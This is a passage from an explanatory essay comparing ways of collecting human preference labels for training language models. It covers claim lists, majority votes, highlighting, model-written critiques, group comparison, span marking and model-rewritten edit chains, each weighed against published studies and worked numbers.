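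The strength of that defence depends on how often the model makes mistakes and whether annotators check for them. *ReqGenX* (2026) tested several models on splitting software requirements documents into claims. In most cases, fewer than 3% of the claims were unsupported by the original text. GPT-4o, the model family behind DxHF, produced no unsupported claims on two sets of documents, but 8.9% of its claims on another were unsupported. If a comparison of two responses involves 40 claims in total, a 3% rate means about one unsupported claim, and 8.9% means three or four. Chat responses may be easier to split than technical documents, but an annotator who relies on the list might still blame a response for something it never said.

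Losing a qualification may be worse than adding a word. If the model shortened A's advice to "Throw it away" and dropped "if you left it out overnight", a careful answer would look careless. An example in DxHF's prompt shows a mild form of this. It splits a sentence that begins "That's why the driver needs to be paying attention" into separate claims about the driver, none of which keeps the "that's why". It also lists two nearly identical claims, one about the driver's own ideas and one about the driver's ideas.

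Duplicate claims make a response look as though it contains more than it does. There is also no standard number of claims in a sentence. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) reports an attempt to write guidelines for splitting German administrative documents. After several rounds of revision, agreement still varied widely between two people, between people and models, and between models. Two prompts could therefore produce lists of quite different lengths from the same response. Annotators who favour longer responses might favour longer lists too, though nobody appears to have tested this.

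The relevance shading could also hide important claims. A claim that some bacteria survive cooking doesn't directly answer "Can I eat it today?", so the model might fade it, even though it explains why leaving food on the counter is dangerous. Shi and colleagues keep faded claims legible for this reason, but fading is meant to let people skim past them.

Splitting an answer into claims doesn't show what the answer leaves out. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked models to compare an answer with a reference text and say whether it was fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. On one dataset, half the answers left out part of the reference. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of these incomplete answers when it split the answer into claims and checked each one. It recognised 46.5% when it judged the answer as a whole, and 87% when it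 split the *reference* into claims and looked for each one in the answer.

These were models, and the incomplete answers were artificial. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand to a looser standard, splitting the answer worked better than judging it whole. The logic still applies to DxHF, whose two lists act as references for each other. B's claim about the microwave shows that A has no reheating advice. But if neither response covers where the rice was kept overnight, no claim or gap on the screen will reveal the omission.

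Claims also can't convey a response's tone, how coherent its argument is or whether it is pleasant to read. Shi and colleagues concede that DxHF is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style. One of their participants warned that people might analyse the claims without getting an overall impression of the response. The fold-back button only partly solves this, because annotators have to recognise when the claims are not enough. For prompts that ask for a story or a message of condolence, a developer would do better to leave the claims out.

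### Asking three people instead

A developer who wants better labels could keep the plain screen and ask more people. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote. If three annotators each match the reference label with probability p, their majority matches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that all three labels match, and the second is the probability that exactly two do. With p = 0.616, the terms are 0.234 and 0.437, which total 67.1%. Three plain labels would therefore do slightly better than one DxHF label at 66.3%, and five would reach 71.0%.

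The formula assumes that annotators make mistakes independently and that every comparison is equally hard. Real annotators tend to go wrong on the same comparisons, for example when a false claim sounds plausible or one response looks more thorough. Suppose each person matches the reference 80% of the time on six comparisons out of ten, and only 34% of the time on the other four. The average is still 61.6%. A majority vote of three raises the match to 89.6% on the first six but lowers it to 26.8% on the other four, where most annotators are wrong. Overall, the majority matches the reference 64.5% of the time, a gain of 2.9 points instead of the 5.5 the formula predicts.

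*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, had annotators compare short summaries and checked their choices against the researchers'. One annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed 77% of the time. The formula predicts 81%, so voting produced a little over half the expected gain. Shared mistakes are one likely cause. Another is that the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, which limits how well anyone could match them. If voting produced the same fraction of the expected gain in the DxHF comparisons, three plain labels would reach about 64.7%, slightly less than DxHF.

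Collecting one DxHF label takes much less time than collecting three plain labels. The table assumes that a plain comparison takes 60 seconds, but DxHF would still be faster at anything over 9 seconds, and Shi and colleagues excluded people who answered in under 10 seconds.

| Method | Seconds per pair | Pairs per hour of work | Match with reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain label | 60 | 60 | 61.6% |
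| One DxHF label | 78 | 46 | 66.3% |
| Three plain labels | 180 | 20 | 67.1% if errors are independent |
| Two plain labels, and a third if they disagree | 148 | 24 | 67.1% if errors are independent |

The last method gives the same majority as always asking three people, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

Training a reward model depends on the number of pairs as well as the accuracy of each label. Sheng and colleagues found that repeated labelling helps most when labels are noisy and new items are expensive to obtain. Generating a new pair of responses costs very little compared with a labeller's time, which favours labelling new pairs over relabelling old ones. For this reason, the OpenAI team usually collected one label per comparison. The team also found that discarding less reliable labels generally made its reward model worse.

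As a rough statistical rule, when errors are random, the value of a label grows with the square of the distance between its accuracy and 50%. Plain labels are 11.6 points above 50% and DxHF labels are 16.3 points above, so a DxHF label is worth about twice as much and takes 30% more time. The case for DxHF is therefore fairly strong if its 4.7-point gain holds up on other texts, and even a gain of about 1.6 points would make up for the extra 18 seconds. By the same rule, a majority vote of three plain labels is worth only about 2.2 times as much as one plain label.

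Majority votes make more sense when each label has to be right, as in a test set. They need no language model, they work for tone as well as facts, and they show which comparisons were close. If the three annotators made errors independently, they would all agree on 29% of pairs, and those unanimous labels would match the reference 80% of the time. A two-to-one vote would match it 61.6% of the time, the same rate as a single annotator.

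## Adding highlights, critiques and other reading aids

A tool can keep the original text and help annotators read it by fading less important words, highlighting others, colouring passages that two responses share, or adding a model's comments beside the text. Annotators can then check the aid against the original wording. Most of the evidence on these aids comes from people reading, searching or checking facts, not from people choosing the better of two long responses.

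### Fading words

*An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that prints some words in grey. A language model repeatedly shortens each paragraph by deleting words, and the words it deletes first appear in the lightest grey. Each shortened version has to be grammatical, so someone who reads only the darkest words still gets full sentences. Gu and colleagues prefer this to a summary because readers can't notice what a summary leaves out but can still read the faded words.

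Eighteen people from university mailing lists each read three passages of about 450 words from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, and answered four questions on each. One passage was plain, one had the grammatical fading, and one had the most common words faded. Readers took 8 minutes 7 seconds on average with the grammatical fading, about a minute less than with plain text, and scored significantly higher. Fading common words greyed out about as much text but produced lower scores than plain text, so the benefit depends on which words the tool fades.

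This test measured only reading comprehension, on single passages that contained the answers to the questions. An annotator comparing two responses also has to notice what is false or missing. Fading could make that harder if the model greys out a condition such as "if you left it out overnight". DxHF can lose conditions too, but fading at least keeps them next to the advice they qualify.

### Highlighting words

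*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) is the highlighting experiment closest to paid labelling. In its main part, 1,337 crowdworkers sorted texts by answering one of three questions: whether a research abstract described a study of older adults, whether it described technology for socialising online, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. Some workers saw no highlights. For others, the team varied the share of texts with useful highlights from none to all.

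Useful highlights on every text saved time on two of the three questions, but didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of them. Workers who got useful highlights on only a third of the reviews were significantly less accurate than every other group, including those without highlights. In a follow-up with six long abstracts per page, highlights cut the median decision time from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, while median accuracy stayed at 67%.

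One result suggests that time saved is a poor measure of how much highlights help. On the question about social technology, workers without highlights took 32.5 seconds and those whose highlights were all useless took 18.5. Ramírez and colleagues think the second group learned to ignore the highlights and look elsewhere, but that should have taken them about as long as having no highlights. Perhaps any highlighting encourages people to read less.

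The team also tried highlights from three programs of the time and judged 18% to 62% of the highlights useful, depending on the program and the question. One program, designed to find answers in a text, highlighted a passage even when the text contained no answer. Current models would choose better passages, but a preference tool that always highlights something in both responses could still make an irrelevant response look relevant.

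A developer also has to choose a highlight style. Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues (2016) ranked nine styles in *Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques* and found that larger type stood out most. Borders and yellow backgrounds also worked well, while italics and wider letter spacing did poorly. In the first of their experiments, according to Jordon Johnson's class slides of the same title, 45 people searched for 20 highlighted words among 673. Some styles interfere with each other, which matters if a tool marks both possible errors and differences between responses. Johnson lists bold type and a yellow background as one safe combination.

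These were visual search tasks, which didn't require participants to understand the text. For preference labelling, a yellow background is probably safer than larger or bolder type. Larger type makes a response take up more of the screen, bold type changes its formatting, and annotators may react to either change.

Highlights can also disrupt reading. Some users of *Scim* (2022), a tool that highlights sentences in scientific papers, complained that the highlights lacked context and that they had to search the surrounding lines for it.

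People may benefit more from highlights they choose themselves, especially if they can choose only a few. Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel had 127 people read a short story and take a 20-question test a day later. One group could not highlight, one could highlight up to 150 words, and one could highlight as much as they liked. The University of Waterloo's *Less highlighting may mean more learning* reports that the group with the 150-word limit scored 11% higher than the group with unlimited highlighting and 19% higher than the group that couldn't highlight. Reading times were similar. Most participants said the limit made them concentrate on the most important parts.

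The experiment measured memory of a story after 24 hours, while an annotator only has to remember the first response for a few minutes. Letting annotators make a few highlights themselves could still help them find key sentences in one response while they read the other. It would also avoid the machine's mistakes about what is important.

### Showing where responses differ

Software that compares two drafts of a document looks for identical words. This works well when one draft is an edited copy of the other, but two models seldom phrase an answer the same way. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, tried three other methods on sets of many responses:

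- colouring phrases that several responses share word for word
- highlighting the five most distinctive words in each response
- giving the same colour to sentences that use similar words at a similar point in their responses

The tool can display the responses in a grid. It can also list matching sentences under one another and grey out the words that repeat the line above.

The third method was the most popular with users, but it might fail on the leftover-rice answers. The two contradictory sentences about the counter share few words and come at different points in their responses, so the method would probably leave them unmatched. DxHF suits this case better because it matches claims by meaning wherever they appear.

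Twenty-four graduate students used both the new tool and a plain list for two tasks. In the first, they chose the best of nine rewritten emails and edited it. The tool made no significant difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the result. In the second, they compared 25 responses from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4 and listed the differences between the two models. They found significantly more differences with the new tool, but they also spent longer on the task (9.7 minutes instead of 8.8), which may explain part of the gain.

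Neither task collected preference labels for training, but choosing an email is much closer to that than the other task, and the tool didn't help with it. However, the email task was easy, since participants could read all nine emails in a few minutes and everyone was happy with their final version. Comparing two long responses on an unfamiliar subject would leave more room for improvement.

Matching colours also tempted people to skip text. One participant stopped reading a sentence on seeing that it had the same colour as an earlier one. This is sensible when there are 50 responses to read, but risky when there are only two. "Eat it within two hours" and "Eat it within two days" would probably get the same colour, although the last word determines which advice is safe. The list with greyed-out repetition handles this better, because "days" would be the only dark word in the second sentence.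 But the list takes sentences out of context, and a legal expert who tested it on trademark disputes felt she needed the surrounding text to understand each sentence.

### Critiques written by a model

Highlights and colours can draw an annotator's attention to a false claim, but they don't supply the knowledge needed to recognise it as false. A model could supply that knowledge in a critique of each response, a short comment that points out possible errors.

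In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these than it did alone. However, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the people and the model together did not outperform the model. Both OpenAI studies focused on finding flaws, which is only one part of deciding which response is better.

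False alarms become a bigger problem as responses get longer. Suppose a response makes 40 claims, two of them false, and a critic flags 80% of false claims but also 10% of true ones. On average it will flag 1.6 false claims and 3.8 true ones, so about 70% of its flags will be wrong. Annotators who check every flag lose the time the critique was meant to save, but if they trust them all, they will rate a mostly accurate response too low.

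Annotators may also anchor on the critique, keeping their judgement close to the first opinion they see. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model, which would defeat the purpose of asking a person.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested one such aid in question answering. They took the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong. People improved mainly by adopting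 correct answers, and got little better at catching the model's mistakes. A preference label collected this way might add little to the model's own judgement, which costs far less.

Xu and colleagues had more success on some tasks when the model split a question into smaller ones and people answered those on which the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages, although that figure comes from at most about 30 questions. Accuracy didn't rise on three tests of detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation and not whether someone in it was being deceptive.

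#### Evidence instead of verdicts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for ways to help people without leading them to copy the model. Crowdworkers judged whether single sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's model, were accurate. An assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The team compared ten versions that showed workers different parts of this material.

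Showing the explanation, verdict and confidence together made people rely on the assistant too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. For the rice question, a panel of this second kind might show a food-safety agency's statement about bacteria that survive cooking, and the annotator would then check both responses against it.

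The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, so the team sent people only the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Unaided people judged 71.3% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. Using people's judgements for these sentences and the assistant's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy over the whole set, which rose to 91.3% when people saw the evidence. Because people judged only 15% of the sentences, this 2-point rise implies that their accuracy on those sentences went from 71% to about 85%.

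As the workers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. An aid that helps new annotators may therefore be useless or harmful to the same people once they have practice.

These experiments used sentences with a known correct label. Anchoring causes further problems with preference labels. Three annotators who read the same mistaken critique are likely to make the same mistake, so a majority vote won't remove it. A reward model trained on their labels would then learn the critic's judgements, while its developers believed they had collected human judgements.

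A tool can guard against over-reliance on critiques by asking for a preference before showing the critique, as the privacy tool in *PrivacyAlign* does. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance. If the tool stores the labels from before and after the critique, researchers can measure how often critiques change people's minds and check a sample of the changes to see whether they were improvements.

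### Comparing groups of outputs

The aids described so far help with one comparison at a time. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead let annotators compare many outputs at once in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They tested their tool on preference labels, but for one-second clips of simulated robots rather than long text.

The tool has two linked views. The left view is a round chart of all the clips, with similar movements next to each other. The innermost segments are single clips, and those further out are larger and larger groups. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain, and coloured lines show the annotator's earlier choices. Clicking two segments opens both groups of clips on the right, where the annotator can remove a clip or move it to the other group before choosing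 the better group.

One choice between two groups of clips produces several preference labels. If one group has eight clips and the other five, 40 pairs are possible, but the tool samples only eight pairs, using every clip at least once. When Kompatscher and colleagues used all the pairs, the robots often got stuck on mediocre movements. InstructGPT's developers had similar trouble when they treated overlapping pairs as independent examples.

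Ten experts in reinforcement learning trained a one-legged robot to hop forward, with 21 minutes of labelling in each tool.

| Result | One pair at a time | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels per person | 204 | 381 |
| Labels that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average score of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

Each choice between groups counts as several labels, so the 87% increase in labels doesn't mean that people made 87% more decisions. The robots' scores varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant with ten people. The experts found the group tool harder to use, and one who did very well with it called it more mentally demanding.

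In a larger test with simulated annotators on six tasks, the final robots scored 69% higher on average with the group tool than with pairs. However, these annotators picked groups by looking up the clips' true scores, which real people can't do. When each method got the same number of preference labels, the group tool's lead over pairs was no longer statistically significant, so most of its advantage seems to come from collecting more labels in the same time.

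That advantage depends on how quickly people can take in each item. A viewer can watch sixteen clips side by side and see almost immediately which robots fall over, but an annotator has to read text one line at a time. Reading sixteen 200-word responses, or 3,200 words, would take about 12 minutes at the essay examiners' pace, and by the end the annotator would have forgotten much of the beginning.

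Groups of texts are also less uniform than groups of movements. Robots whose joints move in similar ways usually perform about equally well, so a verdict on a group of clips is fair to each clip. But two responses about rice can be nearly identical except that one says "safe" and the other "unsafe". Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their chart would work for outputs that differ in thousands of ways, such as those of language models.

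### Options still open for text

Shi compares six labelling tools, three for simulated agents such as robots and three for text. The text tools are DxHF and the ones used for HH-RLHF and InstructGPT. The comparison isn't exhaustive, but it shows that tools for text have varied much less.

| Design choice | Tools for simulated agents | Tools for text |
|---|---|---|
| What annotators see | Two clips, a map of robot positions or a chart of movements | Full responses or lists of claims |
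| Who chooses what to compare | The tool in one, mainly the annotator in two | Always the tool |
| What annotators judge | Two clips, several clusters or two groups | Two responses, or a list of four to nine |

None of the three text tools gives annotators an overview of many responses or lets them choose which to compare. Shi also suggests that future tools could summarise long responses, mark possible problems or show a model's intermediate reasoning. The results on rater assistance are a reason to be cautious about showing this reasoning, because it may persuade annotators even when it is wrong.

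Group comparison might work better for text if it grouped sentences instead of whole responses. If four out of nine responses say that rice is safe after a night on the counter, a tool could collect those four sentences, show them beside a quotation from a food-safety agency and have the annotator judge the claim once instead of four times. The annotator would still have to read the responses to compare their tone and completeness. Gero's sentence matching and Jain's evidence panel already provide most of the parts, though none of the six tools combines them.

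## Collecting feedback on parts of a response

An annotator who spots the dangerous sentence in response B can only vote against B as a whole. That vote also counts against the other seven sentences, including the useful ones about reheating. A tool could instead let annotators mark the bad sentence, label what is wrong with it, or rewrite it.

### Why one verdict doesn't show which part earned it

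A language model writes one token at a time, and training makes each token more or less likely. But the reward model gives only one score for the whole response. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the last token receives the entire score and earlier tokens receive only the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A second network, the critic, estimates at each token what the final score will be. If its estimate drops sharply after the sentence about the counter, that sentence gets most of the blame. But the critic also learns from whole-response scores, and the credit it assigns in long responses can be very noisy.

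Some newer methods drop the critic and treat every token alike. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) explains that this spreads the penalty for an error over the whole response, where credit for other qualities can outweigh it. DPO has a similar problem, because it raises or lowers the probability of a response as a whole.

A preference between two whole responses doesn't show which parts led to it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Large amounts of data reduce this problem. For questions about leftover food, for example, reheating advice will appear in many winning responses, and claims that food is safe after a night on the counter will appear in many losing ones, so a reward model can eventually learn to score the two differently. Labels on parts of a response could achieve the same result with fewer responses, provided that annotators can give them quickly and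 reliably.

Software can also divide up the single score. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) gives each sentence a share of the response's reward, then splits each share among the sentence's tokens. Suppose B earns a reward of −1, and the software assigns 70% of it to the sentence about the counter and 5% to the reheating advice. Training then discourages both, the first much more strongly, because each share has the same sign as the reward for the whole response. Rewarding the reheating advice would require a separate judgement of it.

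### Labels for sentences and error types

For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues asked 15 crowdworkers to mark three kinds of error in a model's answers to factual questions. The workers had Wikipedia passages to check the answers against. Two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a sentence contained an error. The team therefore converted the marks into labels for fixed units of text and trained a separate reward model for each kind of error.

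| Error | Unit | Agreement between workers | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% | 70.9% |

Chance agreement inflates some of these figures. Workers found 75% of the responses incomplete, so 85% agreement on missing information corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

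During training, the language model receives a reward at the end of each unit:

reward = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ − drift penalty

R₁ is +1 for a unit without a relevance error and −1 for a unit with one, and R₂ does the same for factual errors. R₃ scores completeness and is added only at the end of the response. The weights w for R₁, R₂ and R₃ were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. B's sentence about the counter is relevant but false, so it scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 before the drift penalty. The reheating advice scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so training can encourage it while discouraging the sentence about the counter in the same response.

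The weights also let the developer decide how to balance relevance against completeness, a decision annotators have to make themselves when they pick the better response instead of marking errors. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made the answers about a third shorter, but also less factual and less complete. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages.

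For comparison, the same workers ranked responses in pairs, and Wu and colleagues trained a second model on those preferences. In a human evaluation on 200 questions, the model trained on error labels made fewer errors of all three kinds. Its overall advantage was much smaller, with people preferring its answers on 30.5% of questions and the other model's on 24.5%, and rating 45% as ties. That is 61 wins to 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

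Although the reward model for preferences was trained on 14,981 pairs, it predicted only 57.2% of held-out choices. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgements of long answers are more ambiguous than judgements of specific errors. That is plausible, but the accuracies of the different reward models aren't directly comparable. Software generated the pairs for the completeness model by matching responses against the workers' corrected answers, so those labels followed a consistent rule. For factuality, always guessing "no error" would have been right for about 68% of the training sentences.

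Both tasks took about six minutes per question, which the paper presents as equal cost. In that time, however, a worker either marked and corrected one response or compared four responses in six pairs.

#### Judging a long summary clause by clause

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) used longer texts. Its 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles averaged just over 200 words. Annotators either rated how faithful a whole summary was to its source or judged each clause as supported or unsupported. The clause judgements were turned into a score for the summary, equal to the share of supported clauses. Three people judged each summary with each method. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators was lower for clause-based scores (6.8 for stories and 7.3 for articles) than for whole-summary ratings (18.5 for stories and 11.8 for articles).

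Some of this improvement comes from averaging over clauses. In a summary of 20 clauses, a disagreement about one clause changes the score by only 5 points, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. The story ratings also came from an earlier study with different annotators. Still, both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, and the clause-based scores gave more precise estimates from the same number of summaries.

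Judging a summary clause by clause is slow. In a related test, annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause, so a summary with 20 clauses would take about 14 minutes. Judging a random half of the clauses preserved most of the ranking (its rank correlation with the full scores was 0.78 to 0.89) but increased the spread between annotators by 30% to 40%.

An average also doesn't show how serious an error is. If the only error in 20 clauses is a claim that cooked rice is safe to eat after a night on the counter, the response still scores 95%. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some clauses matter more than others, and that no single measure of importance would suit every subject and reader.

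### Marking spans

A span is a stretch of text that the annotator selects, from a single word to several sentences. The most careful tests of span marking come from machine translation. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had annotators highlight errors, label each one minor or major, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. An older method also requires annotators to categorize every error. Leaving out the categories cut the typical time per passage from 49 to 34 seconds, and the scores ranked translation systems about as well.

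When the team ignored the annotators' final scores and calculated scores from the marked errors alone, the rankings got worse. Marking errors first may help annotators score the passage, but the marks don't contain everything that goes into the score.

Annotators also mark errors inconsistently. When annotators using the older method repeated the task two months later, they marked an error that overlapped with one of their own earlier marks in only 29% of cases. Unmarked text may also contain errors. The team replaced parts of some translations with random words, and annotators using the new method gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but marked the nonsense only 56% of the time. A training method that treats all unmarked text as good would therefore reward some serious errors.

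*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that error marks made by people or software improved when expert annotators revised them. Starting from software's marks saved annotators 12% of their time for Chinese-to-English translations and 2% for English-to-German. In preference labelling, annotators may accept the marks they are shown, which is also a risk with model-written critiques.

Feedback may help training even if it doesn't show where the errors are. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked ten people, most of them translation students, to mark wrong words in some German translations of TED talks and to correct others. Both kinds of data raised a translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 23.9 to 24.6. Kreutzer and colleagues then replaced the marks in each sentence with one number, the share of words marked. The model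 still reached 24.5, against 24.1 for random marks, so most of the benefit remained without the locations. Locations may matter more in a page of text, where each wrong word is surrounded by far more correct ones than in the single sentences used here.

### Letting experts edit the text

A mark shows only what the annotator dislikes, whereas a correction also shows what they would prefer. In the TED experiment, correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. Corrections were more consistent between people, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 compared with 0.20 for marks, but people also changed things that didn't need changing. They left 26% of sentences untouched when marking and only 0.3% when correcting.

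*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) describes a larger editing project. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing edited 1,057 paragraphs written by three language models, averaging 205 words per paragraph. For each edit, they selected a span, typed a replacement and chose one of seven categories, such as cliché or awkward wording. They made about eight edits per paragraph. A batch of 25 paragraphs typically took three hours and paid 100 dollars, or about seven minutes and 4 dollars per paragraph. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, the overlap between their chosen spans averaged 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap.

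The edited paragraph can serve as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one, as in Anthropic's 2022 tool. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained reward models on such pairs in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025). Their models were 74% accurate on a benchmark of writing preferences, where the general-purpose models they tested did little better than chance. A reward model could do well on edited pairs just by recognising human phrasing, so a test that used only model-written drafts is more informative. In that test, nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time.

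One person can point out problems in a response and another can edit it to fix them. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset built with more than 7,000 annotators, some wrote comments on responses and others revised the responses to address those comments.

### Marking by people, rewriting by a model

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had the language model itself do the revising. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, then wrote two answers to each question.

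Annotators highlighted what they liked in green and what they disliked in red. For each highlight, they ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy", and could add their own. Then they chose the better response. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per response. Going by the published totals, a highlight averaged about 80 words.

Llama then received the response, all the feedback on it and the source document, with instructions to fix the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. Each step produced a complete new version. Software rejected any chain of versions that broke the rules, for example by making several edits in one step, and Llama tried again.

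Suppose that an annotator dislikes three things in a shortened version of response B: a false claim, reheating advice with too little detail and a pointless last sentence. The chain might look like this:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Leaving it on the counter overnight does no harm. You can reheat it in a microwave. Rice is popular in many countries. |
| After step 1 | Throw it away if it was on the counter overnight. You can reheat it in a microwave. Rice is popular in many countries. |
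| After step 2 | Throw it away if it was on the counter overnight. If it went into the fridge soon after cooking, reheat it until it is steaming hot. Rice is popular in many countries. |
| After step 3 | Throw it away if it was on the counter overnight. If it went into the fridge soon after cooking, reheat it until it is steaming hot. |

Each version becomes the preferred response in a pair with the version before it, so this chain yields three training pairs. The versions in the first pair differ only in the sentence about the counter. The rest of the text is identical and largely cancels out in a DPO-style loss, so training mainly penalizes the false claim.

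The example also shows a weakness. After step 1, the response tells the user to throw the rice away and then explains how to reheat it. CH-Wang and colleagues concede that versions in the middle of a chain may be inconsistent, and that a step may not improve the response. Training relies on the new versions being better, but no annotator confirmed that they were.

#### Results

The team collected 277 chains with 1,303 steps and used them to train several versions of Llama. Four people compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts, and a GPT-4 judge compared answers to 138. The scores are Elo ratings, which are rescaled Bradley-Terry scores.

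| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Plain comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First step over original | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Last version over original | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| A sample of single steps | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All single steps | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The chance that one model beats another is

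P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

With human judges, the gap between all single steps and plain comparisons is 169 points, an expected win rate of 73%. The 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points (win rates of 51% to 81%), because the human judges made only 263 comparisons, about 13 for each pairing of the seven models tested. (The seventh, trained only to imitate the final versions, did no better than the original Llama.) The GPT-4 judge made 2,898 comparisons and found a larger gap, so the direction of the result is fairly secure.

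The cause of the gap is less clear. The rewriting could have improved the answers even without human marks, and the experiment had no control in which Llama revised its answers unaided. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives an idea of how much such a control might matter. On hard prompts, a rewriting model fixed the problem 54.7% of the time with user feedback and 48.5% of the time without it.

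*Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) reports that a general request to improve an answer produced better answers than the originals, and that feedback locating the errors improved them more. Feedback from an error-detecting model led to better rewrites than detailed human feedback did. CH-Wang and colleagues have not yet tried replacing their annotators with a model.

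A model's rewrite can also be wrong. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) describes a translation pilot in which human marks doubled the number of edits a model made to the marked words, and nearly 70% of the edits were correct. If the steps in a chain were wrong as often, almost a third of the training pairs would teach the model a mistake.

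Length may have contributed too. Llama's instructions were to keep each edit about as long as the original. But in the paper's example, one sentence about a restaurant's nacho toppings became two much longer ones. The Elo ratings don't correct for length, which sways both human and model judges.

The paper's figure of 277 plain comparisons is also puzzling, because annotators saw responses two at a time, so 277 responses should give about 139 comparisons. If the baseline model trained on half as many pairs as the other models, the test was unfair to it.

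CH-Wang and colleagues found these gains in a model with 8 billion parameters, which made plenty of mistakes for annotators to mark. They don't know whether the method would improve the strongest models, whose errors are harder to find and fix.

#### What the annotators agreed on

Four annotators worked on the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which response was better, with a kappa of 0.47, but hardly at all on which spans to mark or why. CH-Wang and colleagues see this variation as information about how preferences differ. They point out that the annotators were not asked to mark every flaw, so one annotator may agree with a mark that only another made.

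That defence is reasonable and testable. A second annotator could say whether they agree with each mark, or compare the first and last versions in a chain without knowing which is which. Until someone does this, a chain is best understood as a model's revisions of a response to fit one person's opinion of it.

### Why more pairs may not mean more information

Marking, explaining and choosing took 455 seconds for two responses, compared with 419 seconds for choosing alone. This 9% increase is surprisingly small, since annotators made an average of about ten highlights and ticked about 40 reasons per pair, and 36 seconds is barely enough time for the clicking. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators already think through such reasons when they make a difficult comparison. If so, marking while reading may make the final choice quicker. The two sets of timings may also have come from items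 of different difficulty or from annotators with different amounts of practice.

One session with both responses produces 10.4 training pairs on average, one from the comparison itself and 4.7 from the steps for each response. That is one pair every 44 seconds, more than nine times the rate of plain comparisons. But these pairs come from one person's reading of two similar texts, and several may record the same complaint. If an annotator marks three passages as too wordy, the third pair adds little to the first two.

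Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n observations from the same source have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

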